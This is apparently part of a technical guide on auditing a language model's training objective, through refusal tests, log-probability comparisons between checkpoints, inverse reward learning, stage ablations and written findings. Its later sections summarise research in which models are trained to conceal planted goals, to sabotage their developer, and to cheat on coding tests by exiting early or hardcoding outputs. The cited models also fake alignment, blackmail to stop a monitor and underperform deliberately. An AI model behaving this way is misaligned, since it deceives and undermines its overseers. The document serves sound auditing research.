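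To test honesty, the reviewer can ask factual questions, including some the model can't answer, and count correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance separately. A model that declines every question makes no false statements, but it isn't useful and may not be honest about what it knows. In a second set of questions, the reviewer can put pressure on the model, for example by having the user insist on a false claim. If pressure increases wrong answers after RLHF but not before, the preference data and the grader are the first things to check.

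Small changes in refusal rate may be noise. With 500 prompts and a refusal rate near 80 per cent, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points if the results are independent, so a drop of less than 5 points is weak evidence of a real change. Using the same prompts for both checkpoints usually reduces the error.

A drop shows when the change happened but may not show the whole cause. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the refusals disappeared during DPO, so the change belongs in the DPO row. But 8.2 points of the drop depended on the text at the end of pretraining, although the two models had looked alike just before DPO. The reviewer can separate these influences by asking the developer to repeat the stage with one entry changed, such as the starting checkpoint or a 5 per cent share of safety data.

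For Nemotron-Cascade 2, an outside reviewer can test only the finished model, so they should ask NVIDIA to run the same refusal tests after SFT and every later stage. If refusals fell during RLHF, the grader, the length terms and the safety blend would all need investigation. If they fell during code or software RL, the first fix to try would be adding safety examples to that stage.

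## Estimating the objective from checkpoints and behaviour

Even a cooperative developer will leave some cells of the ledger empty, and a few of the filled ones may be wrong. The reviewer can use the model to estimate part of what is missing. The best evidence is the probabilities that the checkpoints from before and after a training stage assign to the same answers. The next best is a sample of answers from both checkpoints. With only the finished model, the reviewer can learn a good deal about its behaviour but much less about which training produced that behaviour.

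### Comparing probabilities before and after a stage

For a stage with a KL penalty, taking logarithms of the closed form $\pi_k\propto\pi_{k-1}\,e^{r_k/\beta_k}$ gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{k-1}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r_k(x,y)}{\beta_k}-\log Z_k(x)$$

To compute the left side, the reviewer runs the same prompt and answer through both checkpoints, adds up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens under each, and subtracts one total from the other. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) writes a model's implicit reward as β times the sum of the per-token differences in log probability. The answer doesn't have to come from either model, so the reviewer can also use edited pairs like those in the goblin procedure.

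These are the figures for the second stage of the three-answer example:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before stage 2 | 0.307 | 0.649 | 0.044 |
| Probability after stage 2 | 0.092 | 0.194 | 0.715 |
| Log ratio | −1.21 | −1.21 | 2.79 |

The term $\log Z$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when answers are compared. A and B have the same $r/\beta$, and C's is higher by 4. That gap could come from a reward difference of 1 with $\beta=0.25$ or 2 with $\beta=0.5$. If the configuration file gives $\beta$, the reviewer can calculate the reward difference. Otherwise, the reviewer still has $r/\beta$ up to a constant, which is all the chained formula needs.

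If the developer supplies only the starting model and the final one, the log ratios for A, B and C are −2.03, −0.03 and 1.97. B is ahead of A by 2 and C is ahead of A by 4, which is the combined effect of both stages. The reviewer would know the composite objective for this prompt but not which stage had favoured which answer.

### What distorts the estimate

The formula assumes that the stage penalised departure from its starting checkpoint. If the developer had instead kept the original model as the reference throughout, stage 2 would have ended at 0.110, 0.031 and 0.858, and the log ratios against its starting checkpoint would be −1.03, −3.03 and 2.97. B would seem to have a lower reward than A, although the stage rewarded them equally, because the penalty undid B's earlier gain.

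This could help identify the reference model for Nemotron-Cascade 2's RLHF. If NVIDIA's checkpoints showed that RLHF had made the behaviour learned in instruction-following RL less likely, the reference might have been the fine-tuned checkpoint. The grader could also have caused this, so the reviewer would still need to ask which model was the reference.

**Early stopping** makes the log ratios smaller than the formula predicts. A reviewer who has the reward code can measure the shortfall. In the earlier length example, a half-point lead with β at 0.03 should produce a gap of about 17. If the gap is only 2, the effective β for that pair is 0.25. This figure will vary between prompts, since some appeared several times in training and others never did. If the gaps grow across checkpoints from the middle of the stage while the ranking of the answers stays the same, the ranking is probably reliable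 even though the sizes of the gaps are not.

Without a KL term, the size of a gap between log ratios does not reliably measure the difference in reward. If the original model is trained with a pass-or-fail reward that accepts B and C and rejects A, the ideal result has a log ratio of 1.20 for both B and C and minus infinity for A. In a real run, A's log ratio would be finite and would depend on how long training lasted. The reviewer could tell which answers had passed but not how much the developer valued passing. GRPO's rescaling adds a further distortion, since the same one-point lead in reward can produce a large gap on one prompt and a small one on another.

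The log ratio needs a different interpretation for supervised fine-tuning. If half the demonstrations give an answer that the old model already gave half the time, the log ratio for that answer is zero, however much the developer wanted it. The reviewer should look at the demonstrations instead.

Long answers also accumulate noise. If training randomly shifts each token's log probability by about 0.1, and the shifts are independent, the total log probability of a 400-token answer drifts by about 2. A gap of 1 between two such answers is therefore weak evidence, but an average gap of 1 over several hundred pairs is good evidence.

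A reviewer can also search for unsuspected preferences by ranking every token in the vocabulary by its log ratio. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) does this with pairs of models and finds that tokens with very low probabilities distort the raw ranking. Its remedy is to weight the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities $p$ and $q$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

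A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, ten times that of a token that goes from 0.2 to 0.4. After weighting, the first token scores about 0.000003 and the second 0.21. The weighted version is better for finding common changes in style, but it would hide a change in a rare but dangerous answer, so the reviewer should use the raw ratio for those.

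The same work compares Llama models with Gemma models, which Meta and Google trained separately, and interprets the difference in their log probabilities as a relative reward. This is a valid description of how the models differ, but no training stage turned one into the other. Any two models have a log ratio, so the reviewer can treat it as evidence about a training stage only if the records show that the second checkpoint came from the first.

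### Inferring a reward from sampled answers

Some developers will provide answers but no probabilities. Long answers almost never repeat, so the reviewer can't estimate their probabilities by counting, but can estimate how often a trait occurs. If refusals of some kind of request rise from 20 to 60 per cent during a stage, their odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, and their log-odds rise by 1.79. Under the closed form, this increase equals $\log(m_1/m_0)$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average exponentiated rewards of answers with and without the trait.

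Counting covers only the traits that the reviewer has thought of. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an attempt to recover the whole reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that scores well, while IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. For a language model, researchers collect two answers to each prompt, $y^-$ from before the stage and $y^+$ from after it, and assume that the reward favours the later one. They represent each answer as a list of numbers $\phi(y)$, taken from a network whose weights stay fixed, and look for weights $w$ that put the later answer ahead. One version uses the Bradley-Terry model again:

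$$P(y^+\succ y^-)=\sigma\big(\alpha\,w^{\top}[\phi(y^+)-\phi(y^-)]\big)$$

where α is a fixed scale. This is the reward-model loss with the two checkpoints in place of a human rater. It also means that IRL in this form needs answers from the earlier checkpoint as well as the finished model.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two very small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to be less toxic, and then tried to recover the reward. On 500 held-out sentences, the recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger, although the figure in the abstract is lower, at "up to 85%". Both were slightly more accurate than the original reward, which is a good result for a toxicity classifier but also shows that the test measures agreement with toxicity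 labels. A recovered reward could do well on it and still differ from the one used to train the model.

They then retrained the models with the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the chance of a toxic continuation was 12.4 per cent before RLHF, 6.7 per cent after training with the original reward and 6.2 per cent after training with the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 per cent. The recovered and original rewards gave similar results for both models, but the original had hardly changed the larger model, so the similarity there is weak evidence that the recovery worked. When the original RLHF had gone badly, the recovered reward for the smaller model was no better than chance, and retraining with it raised toxicity to 16.5 per cent.

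Joselowitz and colleagues also built their pairs around the trait that the reward was about, taking non-toxic answers from the trained model and toxic ones from the earlier model. A reviewer looking for an unknown reward can't choose pairs that way.

#### A range of rewards instead of one

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a probability distribution over the weights $w$, to include rewards that fit almost as well as the best one. They start with a broad distribution, narrow it using a fifth of the answer pairs, and use the result as the starting point for the next fifth. They tested models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, mostly on toxicity.

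After five rounds, the recovered reward ranked the later answer higher in 75 per cent of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and in 77 per cent for one with 8 billion. On a helpfulness task, the figure was about 73 per cent for both. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Even a perfect copy of the original reward would fall short of 100 per cent, because the trained model sometimes writes the worse answer.

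Recovered rewards with similar accuracy can train models that behave differently. In a comparison on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy was 76.0 per cent after one round and 75.2 per cent after five. But when Bou and colleagues trained a model on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxicity by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote normal sentences, and toxicity fell about as much as with the original reward. A reviewer who has recovered a reward should therefore train a small model on it and read what the model writes, as well as reporting how many pairs the reward gets right.

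The narrowing was modest. Bou and colleagues measure it by summing the log variances of all the weights, and this sum fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers Llama 3.2 1B uses to represent text, the typical standard deviation fell by only about 16 per cent, so many different rewards remained plausible.

The method can also flag answers that the plausible rewards score differently. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance of the estimated reward identified the affected answers far better than a toxicity classifier did. Uncertainty also rose with an answer's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989, but this is almost inevitable with a linear reward because more extreme features multiply the uncertainty in the weights. High uncertainty is useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs,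 but it doesn't show whether training pushed the model in a different direction on them.

#### Learning from the pairs that do not fit

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives extra weight to pairs that the current estimate gets wrong or scores almost equally. The idea is that difficult pairs rule out more rewards than easy pairs do. Patel and colleagues used 20,000 pairs for each of four models with 135 to 410 million parameters. On 10,000 comments from a public toxicity dataset, the new method was right about 82 per cent of the time, while standard IRL was right 77 per cent of the time. Retraining a 360-million-parameter model with the recovered reward reduced toxicity to 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for standard IRL and 4 per cent for the original reward.

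They also measured how far each recovered reward was from the original, after removing differences of scale and offset. This is the more relevant test for a reviewer. The version that classified best had an F1 score of 0.802, against 0.760 for the comparable standard method, but its reward was further from the original (0.822 against 0.709). The version closest to the original, at a distance of 0.628, classified no better than standard IRL. The paper's text says the best classifier had the smallest distance, but its table shows otherwise.

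Patel and colleagues prove that stricter treatment of the difficult pairs leaves a smaller set of possible rewards. The smaller set is not necessarily more accurate, because requiring a wide margin between two answers rules out the original reward if it scored them almost equally.

All three teams knew what the reward was about, and the models were small by current standards. The results support IRL as a way to check a suspected reward for a single trait. None of the studies recovered the several competing rewards of a full training sequence.

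### Audits of planted objectives

In an audit, researchers plant an objective in a model, and investigators try to identify it without being told what it is. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits Marks and colleagues with introducing the exercise earlier that year, using a model trained on an exploitable reward model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) add in *AuditBench* that the audited model, which came from work at Anthropic, had also learned to conceal its objective. Three of the four human teams found it.

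Marks and colleagues also introduced a sampling technique, since used in later audits, in which the investigator gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training against disclosure applies mostly to what the model writes as the assistant, so the text it writes for the user can reveal what its training data was like.

Anthropic then gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and examine the model's internal activity (interpretability). *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent succeeded. In one example, it guessed from the internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

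#### Five models and a two-hour limit

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested what an auditor could find from behaviour. The team started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work and trained three models to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two harmless models served as controls. An automated agent called Petri held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher had two hours to judge each of the five models from the results.

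The researcher got all five right and was more than 97 per cent confident in identifying the saboteurs. Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations had nearly always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. For example, if ten conversations out of 2,100 score 10 and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.04. The researcher succeeded by reading the conversations with the highest scores, and a reviewer should do the same.

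Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide, which made this test easy in one important respect. One saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

#### Fifty-six models that resist questions

Sheshadri and colleagues made the problem harder and more varied. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests or scepticism about AI regulation. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour and training methods.

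The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in most runs it had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool needs | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5 |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | Chat | 30.9 |
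| Prompts written by a helper model, continued as plain text | Control over the chat format | 58.0 |
| The same, with the model writing the user's message | Control over the chat format | 53.2 |
| The same, with the start of the reply supplied | Control over the start of replies | 51.6 |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Weights | 22.3 |

More access did not guarantee better results. Honesty steering led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Other tools for examining the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on the easiest targets, but made results slightly worse on models given the stronger training against confessing. The most useful tool was a helper model that wrote many varied prompts. When a tool required the agent to write its own text for the model to continue, the agent never used it in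 two-thirds of the runs.

How the developers trained the model mattered as much as the tool. The average success rate across tools was 51 per cent for models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing, and 22 per cent for models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 points. Ordinary post-training uses example conversations far more than documents about the model, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for a reviewer. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in normal training.

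A reviewer can also ask the model about its objectives. *Spilling the Beans* trains a model to report them, which requires no access to the model's training data or activations, though the reviewer would need permission to fine-tune it. The models in *AuditBench* often confessed to their planted behaviours before they were trained not to. But the trading-ship models described earlier endorsed their charter equally often whether or not they followed it, so a reviewer should check any self-report against the model's behaviour.

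### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

A reward is non-identifiable if other rewards fit the behaviour equally well. Patel and colleagues cite formal work by Skalse and colleagues (2023) showing that whole classes of rewards remain indistinguishable under standard assumptions about how behaviour follows from reward. More data of the same kind can't separate the rewards within a class.

A reviewer who has only the finished model cannot tell from its answers how much is due to the rewards and how much to the starting model's preferences. This ambiguity is more serious than the unknown constant and the unknown β. In the three-answer example, the finished model's probabilities are 0.092, 0.194 and 0.715. If the reviewer assumes that all three answers were equally likely at the start, the implied values of $r/\beta$ are 0 for A, 0.75 for B and 2.05 for C. The true values were 0, 2 and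 4. The estimates for B and C are too low because the starting model strongly preferred A.

Joselowitz and colleagues found the same problem in practice. Eight of the rewards they recovered for the smaller model had F1 scores above 0.80, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. They regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. It is a problem for a reviewer, however, because training on one of these rewards rather than another could produce a different model.

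Rewards for traits that occur together are similarly hard to distinguish. If all the longer answers in a sample are also more hedged, a reward for length and a reward for hedging explain the sample equally well. If the reviewer has both checkpoints, they can separate the two rewards by comparing the log ratios of edited answers, as in the goblin procedure.

Testing can also miss behaviour that appears only on prompts nobody tried. One model in *AuditBench* was trained to give only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat, because the agent had no reason to claim to work there. When it had the model write the user's messages, the invented users mentioned Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs. Without such a hint, a reviewer would need luck to find the behaviour. Rare behaviour is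 hard to catch even on the right prompts. If it appears once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

### Whether behaviour alone is enough

A developer might argue that this reconstruction is unnecessary because users encounter only the model's behaviour, and if that behaviour is good, the objective behind it doesn't matter. Some evidence supports this argument. Treutlein and colleagues caught every saboteur without consulting training records, and the most successful tools in *AuditBench* relied on the model's text. Records can also mislead. For example, someone who read the description of OpenAI's "Nerdy" reward might not have expected goblins in the model's output.

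But the argument requires much more behaviour than anyone can observe. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit in which investigators who could see only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. The training record can narrow the search in such cases. A reviewer who knew that a grader had favoured agreement would test for sycophancy first, rather than rely on a general sample to reveal it.

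A reviewer also can't tell from behaviour what a different training recipe would produce, which they need to know whenever the developer plans an update. Two models could give the same results on every test, both answering C with a probability of 0.715, even though the first got this preference from the second stage's reward and the second got it from pretraining, with no later stage affecting it. If the developer drops the second stage from the next version, the first model's probability of answering C falls to 0.044, while the second model's stays at 0.715.

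## Testing the reconstruction and writing the finding

A reviewer who fills gaps in the ledger by studying the model will produce a reconstruction that fits the model, whether or not it is right. A better check is to use the reconstruction to predict something that wasn't used to build it. The reviewer should write down and date the prediction before anyone measures the result, and state what result would count as a failure.

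### Predicting the change at each stage boundary

The test that takes the least compute compares the checkpoints from before and after a stage. The reviewer reads the stage's row, predicts which scores will rise, fall or stay level, and then runs the same benchmarks on both checkpoints. This needs no training, but running a reasoning model on long problems still takes compute. Ettinger and colleagues used between 10 and 20 per cent of their compute on evaluation while developing the recipe for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

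Olmo 3 Think makes a good practice case because its scores after SFT, DPO and RL are public at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. It isn't a true test, because a reviewer could have seen those scores before predicting them.

The RL row has about 105,000 prompts. Mathematics and instruction following each make up 29 per cent, code 22 per cent and general chat 20 per cent. Programs score the answers in the first three categories, and a Qwen3 model judges the chat answers. There is no KL penalty, and none of the prompt sources is a safety dataset. The table compares what a reviewer might predict from this row with the change in points between the DPO checkpoint and the first released model.

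| Benchmark | Prediction | Change at 7B | Change at 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMEGA (mathematics) | Rise | +4.5 | +5.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | Rise | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | Rise | +12.3 | +8.4 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar instructions) | Rise | +13.3 | +13.2 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | Rise | +1.5 | −4.4 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | No change | −1.0 | −5.1 |
| Safety | No change or fall | +3.0 | +3.5 |

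Some of these changes could be noise. Ettinger and colleagues measured how much most of the scores vary across repeated tests of the same model. If that standard deviation is $s$, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so a change should exceed about $2.8s$ before a reviewer relies on it. This threshold is 3.5 points for AlpacaEval, 2.5 for IFEval and 0.4 for PopQA. The larger model's drops in chat and factual recall both exceed their thresholds. The smaller model's scores are averages of three runs, which reduces the AlpacaEval threshold to 2 points, but its rise of 1.5 is still below that.

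The predictions for mathematics and instructions succeeded at both sizes. The prediction for chat failed at 32 billion parameters, although a judge rewarded good chat answers throughout. PopQA scores rose during DPO and fell during RL in both sizes of Olmo 3 Think and both sizes of Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without reasoning first. Nothing in the RL row would lead a reviewer to expect the drop during RL, so the ledger is probably missing something.

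The safety result fits the reconstruction least well. When Ettinger and colleagues extended the larger model's RL from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same data, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. This may be because some of the chat prompts, which came partly from real conversations, were harmful and the judge scored refusals higher. A reviewer could check this by giving the judge pairs of answers to such prompts. But RL barely changed the larger Instruct model's safety score and lowered the smaller one's by 2.3 points, so higher scores for refusals can't fully explain the result.

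A count of successful predictions can also make the reviewer's reconstruction look better than it is. Of 17 scores for the larger Think model, 14 rose during DPO and 14 rose during RL. Someone who knew nothing about the training and always predicted a rise would have been right 82 per cent of the time. The reviewer should give more weight to correct predictions of a fall, or of which scores would rise most. It also helps to include benchmarks that the developer did not use to choose checkpoints, since selection alone can raise a score.

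We can use the DPO row to predict the relative size of Olmo's improvements. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. If DPO teaches the difference between these two models, Olmo should improve most on the benchmarks where the gap between their scores is widest. On the ten benchmarks with scores for all three models, the rank correlation between this gap and the larger Olmo's improvement is about 0.5. The correlation is positive, as predicted, but with ten benchmarks it could easily be due to chance.

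On IFEval, the larger Qwen model leads the smaller by 25 points, yet Olmo's score fell after DPO. The published results tables disagree on how far. One shows a drop from 83.9 to 80.6, and another from 83.7 to 82.3. Only the first drop, of 3.3 points, is large enough to count. The 7-billion-parameter model's score also fell, by 2.0 points averaged over three runs, so the prediction probably did fail.

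### Removing or swapping a stage

A test that takes more compute is to retrain the model without one stage, or with a different method in its place. Ettinger and colleagues did this with the smaller model, running 1,000 steps of RL from the SFT checkpoint and from the DPO checkpoint.

| Stages completed | Average of ten benchmarks | BigBenchHard (reasoning) | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
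| SFT | 70.1 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 45.8 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 83.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 |
| SFT and RL | 71.9 | 83.2 | 70.7 | 42.7 |
| SFT, DPO and RL | 74.1 | 86.8 | 73.4 | 50.2 |

To see whether one stage changes the effect of another, the reviewer can calculate the interaction for each benchmark $k$:

$$I_k = s_k(\text{SFT, DPO, RL}) - s_k(\text{SFT, DPO}) - s_k(\text{SFT, RL}) + s_k(\text{SFT})$$

If the two stages' effects simply add up, $I_k$ is zero. It is +4.0 for BigBenchHard and −4.6 for LiveCodeBench. RL raised the LiveCodeBench score when it followed SFT and lowered it when it followed DPO. Both interactions are well outside the noise from repeated testing, while GPQA's +4.7 is not, because GPQA is the noisiest benchmark in the set. For the average, $I_k$ is −0.4, which on its own would suggest that DPO and RL hardly affect each other.

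These scores come from one training run per combination, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The released 7-billion-parameter model also went through RL from the DPO checkpoint, but it scored 88.2 on IFEval, compared with 82.3 for the model in this experiment. The run lengths may have differed, but the 5.9-point gap is nearly as large as the 6.4 points that RL added in the experiment.

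Ettinger and colleagues also changed the loss. They took an intermediate SFT checkpoint that averaged 70.3 and trained it further on the preferred answers from the DPO data. The average fell to 64.5 with SFT and rose to 72.9 with DPO, which also used the rejected answers. The loss therefore made a big difference here, even with the same preferred answers. IFEval fell from 79.7 to 76.0 with SFT and to 75.2 with DPO, which suggests that the Qwen answers, not the loss, caused that drop.

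The cost depends mainly on the size of the model. Ettinger and colleagues needed five machines for seven days to train the smaller model on its RL data once. At their price of $2 per GPU-hour, and assuming eight GPUs per machine, that is about $13,000. The extra 21 days of RL for the larger model used 224 GPUs, which comes to about $226,000 at the same price.

Adding or removing a single data source takes less compute. Ettinger and colleagues ran small SFT experiments with 100,000 reasoning examples and up to 100,000 from one other source. Adding examples of precise instruction following, written for a range of invented personas, raised IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Adding safety examples raised AlpacaEval from 19.0 to 33.0, an effect few reviewers would have predicted from a ledger entry labeled "safety".

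### When small reruns mislead

Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it at 32 billion, where not every small-scale result held. In the small-scale tests, RL on instruction following alone raised IFEval but lowered AlpacaEval, while a mix of domains kept both high. At 32 billion parameters, AlpacaEval fell even with the mix, ending 9.5 points below its DPO level after the extended run. Merging two midtraining runs raised the larger model's mathematics average to 69.7, from 66.8 and 65.4 for the separate runs, although early experiments with merging on the smaller model had shown no similar gain.

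Very small models can also score no better than chance on hard benchmarks, whatever effect the training had. Ettinger and colleagues dealt with this by measuring how much probability a small model assigned to the correct answer instead of whether it produced that answer. A reviewer can do the same, but this measures the behaviour in question less directly.

Removing one stage may unintentionally change another. For the smaller model, Ettinger and colleagues generated eight answers to each RL prompt from the starting checkpoint and dropped any prompt that the model solved more than five times. Removing DPO changes the starting checkpoint, and therefore which prompts pass the filter. They tried both prompt sets on the SFT checkpoint and found similar results, so the filter did not matter much in this case. A reviewer who can't test both prompt sets should record that two rows changed.

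As with the test of stage order, the developer should repeat one run with a new seed and, if the budget allows, run the test at two model sizes. An effect with the same sign at both sizes is reasonable evidence of its direction in the full model, but its magnitude there is much less certain.

### Predicting what happens when two rows conflict

The third test is to find prompts on which two parts of the reconstruction favour different answers. These prompts are the most informative because rival reconstructions may agree on all other prompts.

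In NVIDIA's RLHF stage for Nemotron-Cascade 2, for example, the grader may give a long, thorough answer a higher score, while the length adjustment gives the shortest answer in a group a one-point advantage over the longest. The reviewer could collect prompts on which the grader scores the longest answer half a point above the shortest. On these prompts, short answers should become more common during the stage if the length adjustment applied as reconstructed, and rarer if the stage rewarded only the grader's score. Prompts on which the grader scores the longest answer two points higher can't distinguish the two reconstructions, because long answers should become more common under both.

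The test takes 16 answers per prompt from each of two checkpoints, so 300 prompts produce 9,600 answers for the grader to score. This takes little compute compared with a training run, and most of the work is in finding suitable prompts. An outside reviewer would have to ask NVIDIA to run the test, since it needs the checkpoints from before and after RLHF.

### Why the objective may not be the model's goal

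A reconstruction could pass all these tests without revealing what the model is trying to achieve. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the strongest case for distinguishing the training objective from the model's own goals. He argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and does not specify what the agent should value. If a developer rewards a robot for picking up rubbish, the reward strengthens whatever processes led the robot to recognise rubbish, look for it and put it away. The robot need not care about the reward, or even represent it.

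The update used in policy-gradient training shows what he means:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \hat A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The reward affects the update only through the advantage $\hat A$. The gradient, which depends on the model's current weights, determines which computations change. A model that solves a coding problem and one that merely recognises the tests can get the same $\hat A$, but the update strengthens a different process in each.

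The writer gwern disputes Turner's conclusion, arguing in a reply cited by the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A system that plans by estimating the reward of each possible action does aim at reward when it acts, but PPO and GRPO don't build in this kind of planning. A language model whose training data covers reinforcement learning could still reason about reward.

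A reviewer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because even if Turner is wrong about some systems, a reward's formula doesn't show how a model will behave in situations where the reward never applied.

### How learning to cheat spread

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models by RL on coding tasks with flawed tests that the models could pass by cheating. The reward concerned only coding, but models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, according to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026).

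When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated but misbehaved less in other ways. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites a reduction of 75 to 90 per cent in this wider misbehaviour. Anthropic also tried ordinary safety training with RLHF afterwards. The misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

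Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which the model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hardcoding the expected outputs. They averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for misconduct. Misalignment rose in runs where the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they didn't. With an inoculation prompt, the cheating models scored about the same as those that had not learned to cheat.

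Another replication had partly different results. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. The two teams used different training environments, so each could be right about the environment it used.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message before RL by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debate. But its stated view poorly predicted the effect of training it to cheat. After RL, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents.

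Inoculation may also hide misbehaviour instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same prompt. When they tested the model with that prompt, 11.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Two prompts with similar wording but a harmless or opposite meaning produced no misaligned answers.

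Diluting the bad data with good data had a similar weakness. When a fifth of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest was helpful chat, under 0.4 per cent of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. With a system prompt that asked for answers in a code template, the figure was 22.3 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues used only SFT, so their results don't show whether Anthropic's RL-trained models have the same weakness.

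The ledger should record the system prompts used in training, since the same reward can produce different behaviour under different prompts. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know the bad training data is unlikely to guess which cues trigger the misbehaviour, but a reviewer with a ledger can write test prompts that resemble each data source. The finding should still cover only the kinds of prompt and task the reviewer tested, and should not claim to identify the model's goals.

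### The written finding

The finding should let another reader see which claims come from documents and which from the reviewer's judgement. The example below is a finding for the extended version of the larger Olmo 3 Think. The use it describes is invented.

| Part of the finding | What to write | Example: Olmo 3.1 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Model, version and intended use | Drafting technical reports in a fixed format, in English, with a person checking facts |
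| Established by documents | Terms with a page, file or log behind them | SFT on about 2.25 million examples; DPO on 200,000 pairs; 2,300 steps of RL with no KL penalty |
| Inferred | Terms the reviewer worked out, with reasons | Qwen answers in the DPO data weakened instruction following before RL restored it |
| Unknown | Missing terms, and what they could change | Training of the outside models that wrote and judged answers; source of the fall in factual recall |
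| Sensitivity to weights and stopping point | What changed when they changed | From 750 to 2,300 RL steps, IFBench rose by 20.5 points and AlpacaEval fell by 5.1 |
| Sensitivity to order | Results of removing or swapping stages | Without DPO, the average was 2.2 points lower in one 7B run; no result for RL before DPO |
| Tests passed | Predictions that succeeded | Mathematics and instruction scores rose during RL at both sizes |
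| Tests failed or not run | Failures and omissions, with equal prominence | Chat, factual recall and safety did not move as predicted; conflict test not run |
| Opinion | A conclusion limited to the tested use | Training strongly favours following exact instructions, at some cost to chat quality; suitable for the stated use |

A real finding would also give the dates of the predictions and the size of the noise on each benchmark.

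The reviewer should decline to give an opinion on a use in any of these cases:

- The developer withholds the data or reward for a stage that directly affects the use, and also withholds the checkpoints from before and after it.
- Two plausible values of a missing setting lead to opposite predictions about the use.
- A prediction that matters for the use has failed, and the reviewer can't explain why.
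- The use involves tools, languages or kinds of prompt that the tests did not cover.
- The developer has trained the model further since the tests.

A reviewer can decline to give an opinion on one use of a model and still give one on another. In the Olmo example, the reviewer can support using the model for fixed-format drafting but should decline to say whether the training makes it refuse dangerous requests. The safety score rose, but nothing in the ledger explains why, so the reviewer can't tell whether the next version would keep the improvement.
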